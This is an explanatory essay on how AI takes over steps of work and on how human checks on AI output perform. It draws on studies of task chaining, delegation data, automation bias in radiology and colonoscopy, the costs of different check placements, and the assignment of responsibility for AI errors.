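Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an "integral task", meaning one so closely connected with a firm's other activities that automating it may require changes to many of them. They contrast it with independent tasks, such as laundering, where a washing machine could replace hand labour and little else had to change. In their mathematical model, a firm carries out several activities, each of which has its own task and also uses one task shared by all. Automating any task has a fixed cost and lowers the cost of each unit of output, but the firm loses something whenever a manual task and an automated one must work together.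 Automating only the shared task creates that mismatch in every activity at once, so it can be a bad choice even when the shared task offers the largest savings.

This explains the slow start better than the slow finish. Part of the early delay was technical, since automatic switches only matched operators for speed and accuracy around 1917. Once AT&T worked out how to convert an exchange, dial service reached 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The remaining delay was mostly economic. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, and 45,000 subscribers make more than a billion pairs, so operators struggled most in big cities. Automatic switches therefore saved the most there and little in small towns.

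Some independent companies went in the opposite order and installed Strowger's switches in small rural exchanges, where it was hard to staff a switchboard day and night. The primary care clinics that bought IDx-DR started without a person for the same reason.

Telephone switching contradicts the claim about entry. Once an exchange converted, callers dialled their own local calls and no operator approved the connection. Wrong numbers did little harm, and callers could easily notice them. The switches did expand across cases, since AT&T first recommended them only for local service in large cities and then extended them to more places. Using city records and census data from 1910 to 1940, Feigenbaum and Gross found that after a conversion telephone companies employed far fewer operators but more engineers, mechanics, managers and service inspectors.

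An integral task can look small on a list of steps. In radiology, marking a suspicious patch is close to an independent task, because everything after it can stay the same. Signing the report is closer to an integral task, because the physician's fee in the United States, the follow-up appointment and the responsibility for mistakes all depend on it. That could explain why AI entered radiology by marking images and has made so little progress toward signing reports, even where it reads images about as well as a radiologist.

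Both histories come from researchers who wanted to explain why automation was slow, so they probably make it look slower than it usually is. Feigenbaum and Gross themselves point out that hybrid seed corn, vaccines and antibiotics spread quickly without major reorganisation of farming or medicine.

### Do AI steps cluster in real work?

Demirer and colleagues tested their chaining model on two large collections of work. The first is O\*NET, a US database that divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. Earlier researchers had labelled each task by whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without reducing quality. The economists used Anthropic's classification of millions of conversations with Claude to find out which tasks people actually give to AI. The second collection comes from APQC, an organisation whose members document business processes such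 as procurement and order management. It contains 13,482 steps in 525 groups.

Testing for chaining requires knowing the order in which people do their tasks, which O\*NET does not record. Demirer and colleagues therefore asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order. APQC's members had recorded the order of their steps, but nobody had labelled those steps for AI use, so the economists gave each step the label of the O\*NET task with the most similar wording. Because many steps had no close match, only 4% of APQC steps count as done by AI, compared with 13% of O\*NET tasks.

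| Test | O\*NET occupations, ordered by GPT-5-mini | APQC processes, ordered by practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an unbroken run of AI steps | 1.45 | 1.16 |
| Rise in the chance that AI does a step if AI does the one next to it | 4 to 6 percentage points, after controls | Too few comparable steps |
| Change in AI's share of steps when suitable steps are more scattered (by one standard deviation) | Too small to distinguish from zero | 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower |

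The runs in both collections were longer than in 1,000 random reshufflings of the same steps, so AI steps cluster, but the runs are short. An average length of 1.45 means that at least 55% of them consist of a single step, and in the APQC processes at least 84% do. If these figures fairly represent how people used AI when Anthropic collected the conversations, most of that use was still at the first stage of the common account.

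For the second test, the economists compared similar tasks in different occupations. Without detailed controls, people were 11 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task just before or after. The effect fell by roughly half, to 4 to 6 points, when the economists compared tasks only within the same family of occupations or the same type of activity. That is still large, given that people use AI for only 13% of tasks overall. With these controls, AI use two steps away made almost no difference, as one would expect if most runs are short.

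The third test was of the model's prediction that people use AI more when the steps that suit it are next to each other than when they are scattered. Demirer and colleagues found this pattern in the APQC processes but could not detect it in O\*NET. They attribute the difference to the quality of the ordering, since practitioners recorded the order of the steps in APQC and a language model inferred it for O\*NET.

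The obvious weakness is that the task order is inferred. GPT-5-mini may tend to place similar tasks side by side, and people who use AI for one writing task will probably use it for another, whether or not they chain the two. The economists' findings held when they tried ten other prompts and when they dropped rarely performed tasks. The method also recovered, to a substantial degree, the known orders of the APQC processes and of eight computer logs that recorded work as it happened. The APQC results don't rely on an inferred order, but two neighbouring steps with similar wording can match the same O\*NET task and inherit the same label, which would produce a run of AI steps even if nobody had linked them.

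A more basic limitation is that nobody recorded where people checked the work. The labels show that people used Claude for two neighbouring tasks, but not whether one person did both in a single request or checked the work in between, so the clusters cannot settle the claim about growth. The economists also had to count both collaborative and delegated use as AI use. They rightly describe their results as associations.

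### How much do people hand over?

Anthropic's Economic Index, the regular study that supplied those labels, also tracks how people work with Claude. It counts a conversation as delegated when the user hands over a task with little or no further input, for example by asking for a translation or pasting back errors until the result works. In collaborative conversations, the user learns from Claude, asks it to check something or develops the work with it over several rounds.

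If checks were steadily becoming sparser, the share of conversations in which users hand over a complete task should rise. Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 reported an increase from 27% to 39%. By the November 2025 sample, however, collaborative use had grown to just over half of conversations on Claude's website and app (52%, then 53% in February 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land).

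Delegation had been dominant among businesses and developers who connect their own software to Claude, but it also fell sharply there in February. PPC Land attributes this to a change in how the workflows were classified. Anthropic (2026) explains in its March report that its coding agent splits a job into many small requests, which the index labels as separate tasks. An agent that completes a whole program may therefore appear in these figures as dozens of small pieces of work, which makes the figures a poor guide to whether AI is completing longer chains of tasks.

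The March report also compared users by experience. Those who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to refine work with Claude over several rounds and less likely to hand over a whole task. Under the common account, we would expect the opposite from someone who comes to trust the tool. But the report compared different people at one time, and the early adopters brought more difficult work and had chosen to keep using Claude.

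The clearest sign that people check AI's work less often comes from a change of product. Anthropic's June report (2026) found that the typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in ordinary chat or in Cowork, its tool for office work, but a single prompt in Claude Code. On a five-point scale of how much the user leaves to the AI's judgement, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average, and about two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more on similar work. A gap remained when both products ran on the same model. People who choose a coding agent are probably more inclined to delegate anyway, but the result suggests that a new tool can remove a dozen interventions at once without any improvement in the underlying AI.

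Anthropic cannot see whether a user who sends one prompt reads the article carefully before publishing it, but its own staff provide a rare view of what happens after AI produces the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that each produced more as they adopted new AI tools. By August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees were building tools to monitor the agents. This is strong evidence for the claim about growth, but only in one company, which makes the agents and whose staff know them unusually well.

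Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 firms that use Claude. Interviewees reported that the most valuable uses often meant reorganising roles and workplaces around AI, as well as adding steps. AT&T's managers faced a similar problem. All 58 firms were Anthropic's customers, so the interviews leave out firms that tried the technology and gave up.

### What firms and workers report

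Surveys of whole economies show wide use and small effects. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports that 44% of employed people in the European Central Bank's euro-area consumer survey use AI at work at least weekly, and about 18% daily. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms used AI. Fortune reported in December 2026 that only a quarter of American businesses did, according to Census Bureau figures. Much of the difference is probably because the Census Bureau counts every small business, and most of these have little use for such tools.

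Nine in ten of the executives said that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. They used it themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Over the next three years, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Similarly, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

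Small returns at this stage are consistent with the chaining model, in which firms gain little until AI is reliable enough for long chains. They are equally consistent with AI saving a few minutes on tasks that matter little, and a survey that covers only profits cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In 2026 the OECD questioned more than 8,000 employers and more than 22,000 workers in the largest recent survey of both groups. Its December brief, *The employment impact of AI*, covers 14 countries and reports no widespread displacement of workers. Few firms said AI had played a major role in staff cuts, but the risk of displacement appears larger for people early in their careers, low-skilled workers and those at large employers. According to Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), 39% of employers that use AI had more staff than a year earlier, 11% had fewer, and over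 70% expected no cuts.

Those numbers are weak evidence about whether firms automate work step by step. Growing firms may be quicker to buy AI, and a firm can automate half the steps in a job without laying off anyone who does it. The OECD ran a similar survey in 2022, but it covered only manufacturing and finance in seven countries and used a different questionnaire, so differences between the two rounds do not show how any particular firm or workflow changed.

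Other surveys cover workflows, but their definitions are loose. *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms* (Tilo, 2026) reports that text analysis and text generation are the leading uses of AI among firms in OECD countries, and that "workflow automation" is also widespread. In *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* from Anthropic, which sells agents, 57% of organisations said they use agents for work with several stages, and 16% for processes that cross teams or run "end-to-end". The 16% figure does not show that agents work unsupervised, because the category includes any process that spans several teams, even if a manager approves every result.

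### High-stakes work is hard to see

None of these studies separates high-stakes work from the rest. Researchers could do part of this with existing data. O\*NET lists the tasks of nurses, pharmacists and air traffic controllers, so they could label each task by the harm an unnoticed mistake would do, then compare the runs of AI steps. This would still miss much of the AI that matters, because the usage labels come from conversations with Claude and so exclude Vara's software, IDx-DR and the system that drives a Waymo. High-stakes fields have often bought AI as a specialised product, and the Economic Index would not include a hospital that used such a product to clear thousands of X-rays without a radiologist.

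Following one workflow over several years would be more useful. Demirer and colleagues tested their ordering method with computer logs that record each action as someone carries it out. A hospital or bank could keep similar logs that also record who or what did each step and whether a person looked at the result. Researchers could then count the AI steps between human checks and the cases that no person saw, and see which changed first.

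## What do human checks catch, and where should they sit?

A log of who checked each AI result would not show whether the checks helped. Radiologists, translators and software engineers all check AI output on the assumption that they will notice its mistakes. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in medicine, where they can show doctors a known mistake and count how many catch it. The share who catch it varies widely, partly because of how hospitals arrange the check.

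### Why watching a machine is hard

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied factories and power plants. Engineers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, along with watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at monitoring automatic systems. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

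Taking over is harder still. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Skills also fade without practice, yet an emergency calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, since their operators get the least practice on the job. She called the operator's job "very boring but very responsible", and Google's test drivers, who napped while their cars drove, had much the same job.

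The closest parallel to this position is a reader who approves hundreds of normal results in a row. A radiologist who reads one image after another is not quite in the same position, because each image requires a decision.

### What wrong advice does to a reader

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

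Those figures probably exaggerate the danger in a clinic. A hospital is unlikely to buy software that is wrong on 30% of its cases, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the AI was simulated. Every image came with advice, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 images the readers would have got wrong without it.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the English screening programme read the same 60 mammograms twice, six weeks apart, first alone and then with a commercial AI system. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, the median reader found 71% of the cancers alone but only 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second in these cases, so they seem to have taken the absence of an AI mark as a sign that the breast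 was normal.

The software's false alarms did not cause the same harm. Readers correctly cleared 14 normal mammograms that it had marked 39% of the time with the AI and 21% of the time without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these images. Six of the ten readers saw a possible cancer on it when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. The AI gave its marks low scores of 10% and 35%, which may have reassured them.

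This was a pilot study of ten readers with little experience of working with AI, and the software was set up to be wrong in nearly half of the cases. The direction of the result is still worrying because the readers were experts in this task.

Less experienced doctors have trouble with false alarms too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable when reading alone but only 23% with the AI. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable with or without it. Experts can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but they get no such prompt when the AI misses an aneurysm.

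### When AI help improves accuracy

Experiments that focus on wrong advice cannot show whether AI does more good than harm, because commercial systems are usually right. At Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, according to Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening*. They were more accurate with AI, and *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This shift in attention could also explain the British result, because it helps when the software marks the right place but does harm when the software marks nothing.

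AI help also improved detection in randomised trials. Readers in the MASAI trial found more cancers with it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can turn into cancer, in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, a category that includes most checking. In tasks where people created something, such as text, teams slightly outperformed the better of the two, though that gain could be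 due to chance.

The result also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are worse than the AI at a task are probably also worse at telling when it is wrong. If so, a human check becomes less useful as the AI improves, which is usually when a firm most wants to rely on the check.

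These experiments all date from before July 2023. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people got feedback on whether their answers were right. Teams tended to do better in those conditions. Explanations from the AI were associated with better teamwork when people also got feedback, and with worse teamwork when they didn't. No study deliberately varied feedback, so the pattern could have other causes. It is still discouraging for screening, where feedback comes late.

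### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023) examines the mistakes people make when they combine their own judgement with an AI's. The researchers had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist saw some cases with only the image, some with the patient's clinical history added, some with the AI's estimated probability of disease added, and some with both. The researchers treated the answers of a panel of five chest specialists as correct.

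The AI's estimates were closer to the panel's than those of 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved about 18% closer to them, but on average they did no better and took 4% longer. The estimates improved their answers when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong and made them worse when it was unsure. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, made the radiologists more accurate.

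Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated its estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a certain shadow is nine times as likely in those who have it. Seeing the shadow should raise the probability to 50%. If the AI then raises an alarm because of the same shadow, the alarm adds no new information. A radiologist who counts it as equally strong new evidence raises the probability to 90%. One who gives it half weight, as the model defines weight, still raises it to 75%.

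Using the experimental data, the economists found that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. Perfectly combining the radiologist's judgment with the AI's estimate would have beaten the AI alone, but the radiologists did not achieve this. The AI was an image classifier published in 2019. Today's systems might shift more cases to the AI, while radiologists who had used one for years might combine the evidence better.

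Evidence from a hospital system shows how hard it is to tell whether that learning happens. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as the hospitals introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

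The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard, and the rejection rate fits both explanations. It is reassuring that mortality did not change, but a few more missed or wrongly diagnosed clots would barely affect it. A joint statement by radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, warns that automation bias can weaken oversight and that some readers of scans make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. To distinguish these possibilities, a hospital would have to check the correct diagnosis in a sample of cases where the radiologist and the software disagreed and a sample where they agreed.

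### Do doctors lose the skill to work without AI?

Polish researchers led by Budzyń tested whether doctors who use AI get worse at working without it. According to Zhou, four centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

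Three months is a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had practised for 28 years on average. They may instead have formed a habit of waiting for the software's prompt, and that habit might disappear as fast as it formed. The patients in the two periods also differed in sex and in how many were sedated, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed.

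A longer study found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half its rooms and compared 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better even without AI, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the team included developers of the software.

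In a reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), two doctors pointed out that, in the same data, doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggest that AI distracts doctors with tiny growths. But the centre did not assign patients to rooms at random, and in the trials that Zhou cites, doctors found advanced growths in slightly more patients when they used AI (12.7% against 11.5%).

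Doctors worry about losing skills more than the evidence yet justifies. In a survey reported by Scientific American, 77% of US physicians said they were concerned, but the Association of American Medical Colleges says there is little evidence so far of widespread loss. Still, even a small loss could matter in an emergency. For example, Vara's ATMON returns a screening site to full human reading when the site's figures drift, which works only if the site still has enough radiologists who can read without AI.

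Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A screening service could likewise have readers do a tenth of their images without AI. Someone who reads 5,000 images a year would then read 500 without AI, including four or five cancers. That would be enough to keep in practice, but too few cancers to show whether the reader was getting worse. A test set with many known cancers would give a clearer answer, although readers who know it is a test will probably look harder.

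### Five places for a check

A person can check AI at several points in a workflow, and each arrangement catches different errors.

| Where people check | What the check catches well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | Early errors, before later steps build on them | Errors in how the steps fit together, and more errors of every kind as the checker tires |
| The final output | Results that look wrong | Early errors behind a plausible result |
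| Cases the AI flags | Errors where the AI is unsure | Errors where the AI is confident |
| A random sample | Common errors, including kinds nobody expected | Nearly all individual errors |
| Statistics for a whole site | Changes that affect many cases | Individual errors, and faults present from the start |

Checking each step matters most when each step builds on the last, because an early error becomes harder to see later. Suppose screening software fetches a woman's earlier mammograms, compares them with the new one and drafts a report, but fetches another woman's images by mistake. Someone checking the first step could catch the mistake by comparing two names. After the comparison, the error looks like a change in the breast, which the report describes in normal medical language. A radiologist who checked only the report would have little reason to doubt it.

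In an invented example, a chain has five steps, and each step introduces 100 errors across 100,000 cases. The person at the end catches 60% of the errors from the last step, and this share halves with each step further back. The final check catches about 116 of the 500 errors. Adding the same kind of check after the third step raises the total to about 209. Checking all five steps separately would catch 300, but would cost five times as much as the final check alone. In the chaining model of Demirer and colleagues, a perfect check at the end makes any check in the middle unnecessary. When checks are imperfect, one in the middle can be well worth its cost.

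Flagging depends on the AI giving a useful signal of when it might be wrong, which is different from a score for how suspicious a case looks. A cancer that the software wrongly clears has a low suspicion score, so a person who reviews only high-scoring cases will never see it. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes software that sorts mammograms into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, and tells radiologists to rely on their own judgement for the uncertain ones. Sensitivity was above 90% with this system, 73% with ordinary AI and 62% without AI. The team behind the system says it needs larger studies. The test images must also have contained far more cancers than a screening service sees, because a third of the women whom unaided readers cleared had the disease.

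Random sampling measures error rates well but catches few individual errors. If one case in 3,000 contains an error, a sample of 2,000 will more often than not contain none. If a software update made errors ten times as common, the same sample would contain six or seven on average. If the update only doubled the rate, the sample would be too small to show the change.

Statistical monitoring uses figures that a site already collects, such as the share of women it recalls. One method, the cumulative sum, keeps a running total of the differences between actual and expected results. Chance differences largely cancel out, so a total that keeps rising or falling indicates a real change, even if each week's figures look normal. Okumura's team used the method to track doctors, and it would work for software too. A site can also test its AI directly. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation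 Bias* (Hall, 2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser advises every institution to run its system regularly on a separate set of images that represents its own patients. Such testing catches a bad update faster than waiting for cancers to appear, provided the institution refreshes the set when its patients or machines change.

### What it costs to catch one error

Suppose an AI system handles 100,000 cases and makes 100 errors. Having a person check a case costs €5, and the person catches 60% of the errors in the cases they check. The 10% of cases rated riskiest contain 70 of the 100 errors. These numbers are invented.

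| What people check | Total cost | Errors caught | Errors that get through | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case, catching 60% | €500,000 | 60 | 40 | €8,333 |
| Every case, catching 20% | €500,000 | 20 | 80 | €25,000 |
| The riskiest 10%, catching 60% | €50,000 | 42 | 58 | about €1,190 |

Checking only the riskiest cases costs a seventh as much per error caught, but it misses 18 more errors than a full check that works well. Catching those 18 means checking the other 90,000 cases for €450,000, or €25,000 per error. A cancer screening service might well pay that, because each error could be a missed cancer, but a firm that publishes product descriptions would not.

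The calculation depends heavily on whether people can keep catching 60% of errors across 100,000 cases. If the volume lowers their catch rate to 20%, checking every case catches fewer than half as many errors as checking only the riskiest tenth, and costs ten times as much. Checking every case catches more errors only if the catch rate stays above 42%. The calculation also depends on how well the measure of risk identifies the cases with errors. If the riskiest tenth contained only ten of the errors, checking it would catch six of them at €8,333 each, no better than picking cases at random.

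The table also leaves out the harm checkers do when they change a correct result. If they wrongly overrule the AI in one of every 500 correct cases, checking everything would introduce about 200 new errors and remove 60. Checking only the riskiest tenth would introduce about 20 and remove 42. The new errors may be less serious, since an unnecessary recall is usually better than a missed cancer. But when an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a checker has to be very careful about disagreeing with it, which may be one reason teams often do worse than a good AI alone.

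### Shared errors and rare ones

The value of a human check depends on how many of the AI's mistakes it catches, and the cases the AI gets wrong are often difficult for people too. If a radiologist and a program each miss 10% of cancers and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of cancers will get past both. If both have trouble with the same faint tumours, as many as 10% could.

Showing the checker the AI's answer can make them more likely to miss what the AI missed. If the software missed 100 cancers, then at the rates in Taib's experiment, readers working alone would find 71 of them, and readers who had seen the AI's output would find 39. A hospital can avoid most of this loss by having the reader record an opinion before the AI's marks appear, as the German study PRAIM did with its safety net. This improves accuracy but takes as much reading time as working without AI. Software teams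 face a similar overlap in errors when the agents that write and review code run on the same model.

Errors are also harder to notice when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rarer in the images they see. About 0.4% of women screened in North America have breast cancer, according to Wolfe, so removing half of the images as normal would raise the share in the rest to only 0.8%. Readers might still behave as though it had risen much more. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* raises the possibility that such a change in the mix subconsciously shifts how readily a radiologist flags an image.

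Random samples of cleared cases contain almost no errors, so people will be least alert when they read them. If they find no errors, it may only be because they had stopped expecting any. A service can test for this by adding cases that it knows the AI got wrong. It would need about 92 of them to measure a catch rate of 60% to within ten percentage points. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. That objection is weaker for an audit of old cases, where a planted error affects no patient.

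### Should people stop checking every case?

The best argument for moving checks away from individual cases is that people have limited attention and spend most of it on results that are already right. The experiments suggest that a person who approves every case after seeing the AI's answer often adds too little to justify their time. Agarwal and colleagues would have radiologists handle some cases alone and leave others to the AI. This makes full use of radiologists' skill on the cases that need it and keeps them in practice, since they make decisions instead of approving the AI's.

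The main argument against relying on samples and statistics is that nobody will notice a confident error in time to help the patient concerned. These checks can reveal that software has missed cancers in a group of women, but usually too late for some of them. An average can also hide a failure concentrated in one group, as when a translation tool worked respectably overall but produced unusable Tigrinya. A site with few Tigrinya speakers would see hardly any effect in its totals.

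People also know things that the AI doesn't. In Agarwal's experiment, the patient's history improved the radiologists' answers, and a system that reads only the image cannot use it. This is a good reason to keep a person on a case, but that person adds more by supplying the missing history or examining the patient than by looking at the same image again and agreeing.

The evidence from before 2025 may also understate how well people can check AI output, because most of it comes from single sessions with unfamiliar tools. People who get regular feedback may learn when to overrule the AI, but nobody has yet shown this in routine practice with errors as rare as those of good software. Until someone does, a legal or professional duty to review each case is weak evidence that the review works, and an organisation that relies on such a duty should measure the share of errors its reviewers catch.

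The choice therefore depends on how much harm an undetected error does and how soon it shows up. Where errors are easy to undo and soon noticed, as with most software, people can check flagged cases and samples and watch the statistics. Where an error may stay hidden for years, as in breast screening, letting the AI handle cases alone is reasonable only after someone has measured how often it is wrong in those cases.

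That measurement takes more cases than many hospitals have. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one cleared case in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect checker would have to examine about 3,000 cleared cases and find no errors. A checker who catches 60% of errors would have to examine about 5,000 and find none. A hospital that clears 2,000 cases a year would need two and a half years to reach that number, even if it checked every case, and by then the manufacturer would probably have updated the software. Small hospitals would have to pool their results with others or keep checking every case.

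## Who answers for errors when AI does part of the work?

Where a check is placed also affects who is blamed when an error is missed. Suppose a screening service sends a woman an all-clear although a tumour was visible on her mammogram. Four parties contributed: the radiologist who signed the report, the service that employs the radiologist, the company that made the software, and whoever connected the software to the image archive and the letter system. The law usually looks first to the radiologist. That is reasonable while AI does one checked step, but it becomes harder to justify as AI does more.

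### From one checked step to a whole case

If the software only marks suspicious regions, the radiologist still reads the whole image and has a full chance to see the tumour, so the ordinary rules of professional negligence apply. The employer often pays any damages. Courts have treated other AI tools the same way. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing improper in using the tool, but held the lawyers responsible for what they had signed.

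Responsibility becomes less clear when AI does several steps in a row. A radiologist who checks only the final draft is unlikely to notice that the software compared the wrong woman's images. The radiologist who signs the report still answers for the mistake, even though someone else decided to put the only check at the end.

When software clears a case alone, no professional has signed anything, so the service that used the software and its maker are left to answer for errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

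| What the AI does | Who could have stopped the error | Who usually answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Marks regions on an image that a radiologist reads | The radiologist | The radiologist and the employer |
| Does several steps before a radiologist checks the draft | The radiologist, if the draft looks wrong; otherwise whoever placed the check | The radiologist and the employer |
| Clears the case alone | The maker, and the service that chose and monitors the software | The service or the maker |

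People have the least control over the errors they are blamed for when one person signs off on a whole chain of steps. In the hypothetical five-step chain used earlier to compare checks, the person at the end caught about 116 of 500 errors but would have been responsible for all of them.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for an error, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

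Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a control room light showed that a valve had been signaled to close, but the valve was stuck open. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. Public accounts of both accidents emphasized human error, and the operators did make mistakes, but the designers had decided what the operators could see and how much practice they got.

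Two famous disasters are too few to show how often operators take the blame unfairly, and courts sometimes hold others responsible too. In 2025 a Miami jury considered a fatal crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance had bent down to look for a dropped phone. The jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one third to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. The verdict came six years after the crash. A professional body can suspend a doctor much sooner than that, so the operator may still suffer first even if a court later spreads the blame.

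### Does a human check make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when nobody is blamed unfairly. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to supervise these algorithms. Some forbid fully automated decisions, while others require that staff be able to overrule the algorithm or that their involvement be meaningful.

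Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, because they often defer to bad advice and overrule good advice. Green also argues that the promise of oversight still reassures the public and lets agencies adopt algorithms they could not otherwise defend. An agency can point to its staff when critics object to the software, then blame the same staff when the software fails. Green would require agencies to prove in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to approve the case through a democratic process.

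Supporters of a named human on every decision reply that a person refused a benefit needs someone to talk to, who can consider facts that are not in the file and give reasons. They also argue that professionals are more independent, because a doctor with a licence to lose can refuse an employer's instruction, while software applies whatever threshold the employer sets. California has adopted this view for health insurance, and since January 2025 only a physician or another qualified professional can refuse care there as medically unnecessary.

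The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave a more general reason in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A machine that learns may act in ways that its maker could not predict and its operator could not control, in which case blaming either seems unfair. Naming a responsible person would close the gap, but if that person has no more control than the operator, it only decides who takes the blame. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, offers a better version. It requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. This need not be the last person to handle the case.

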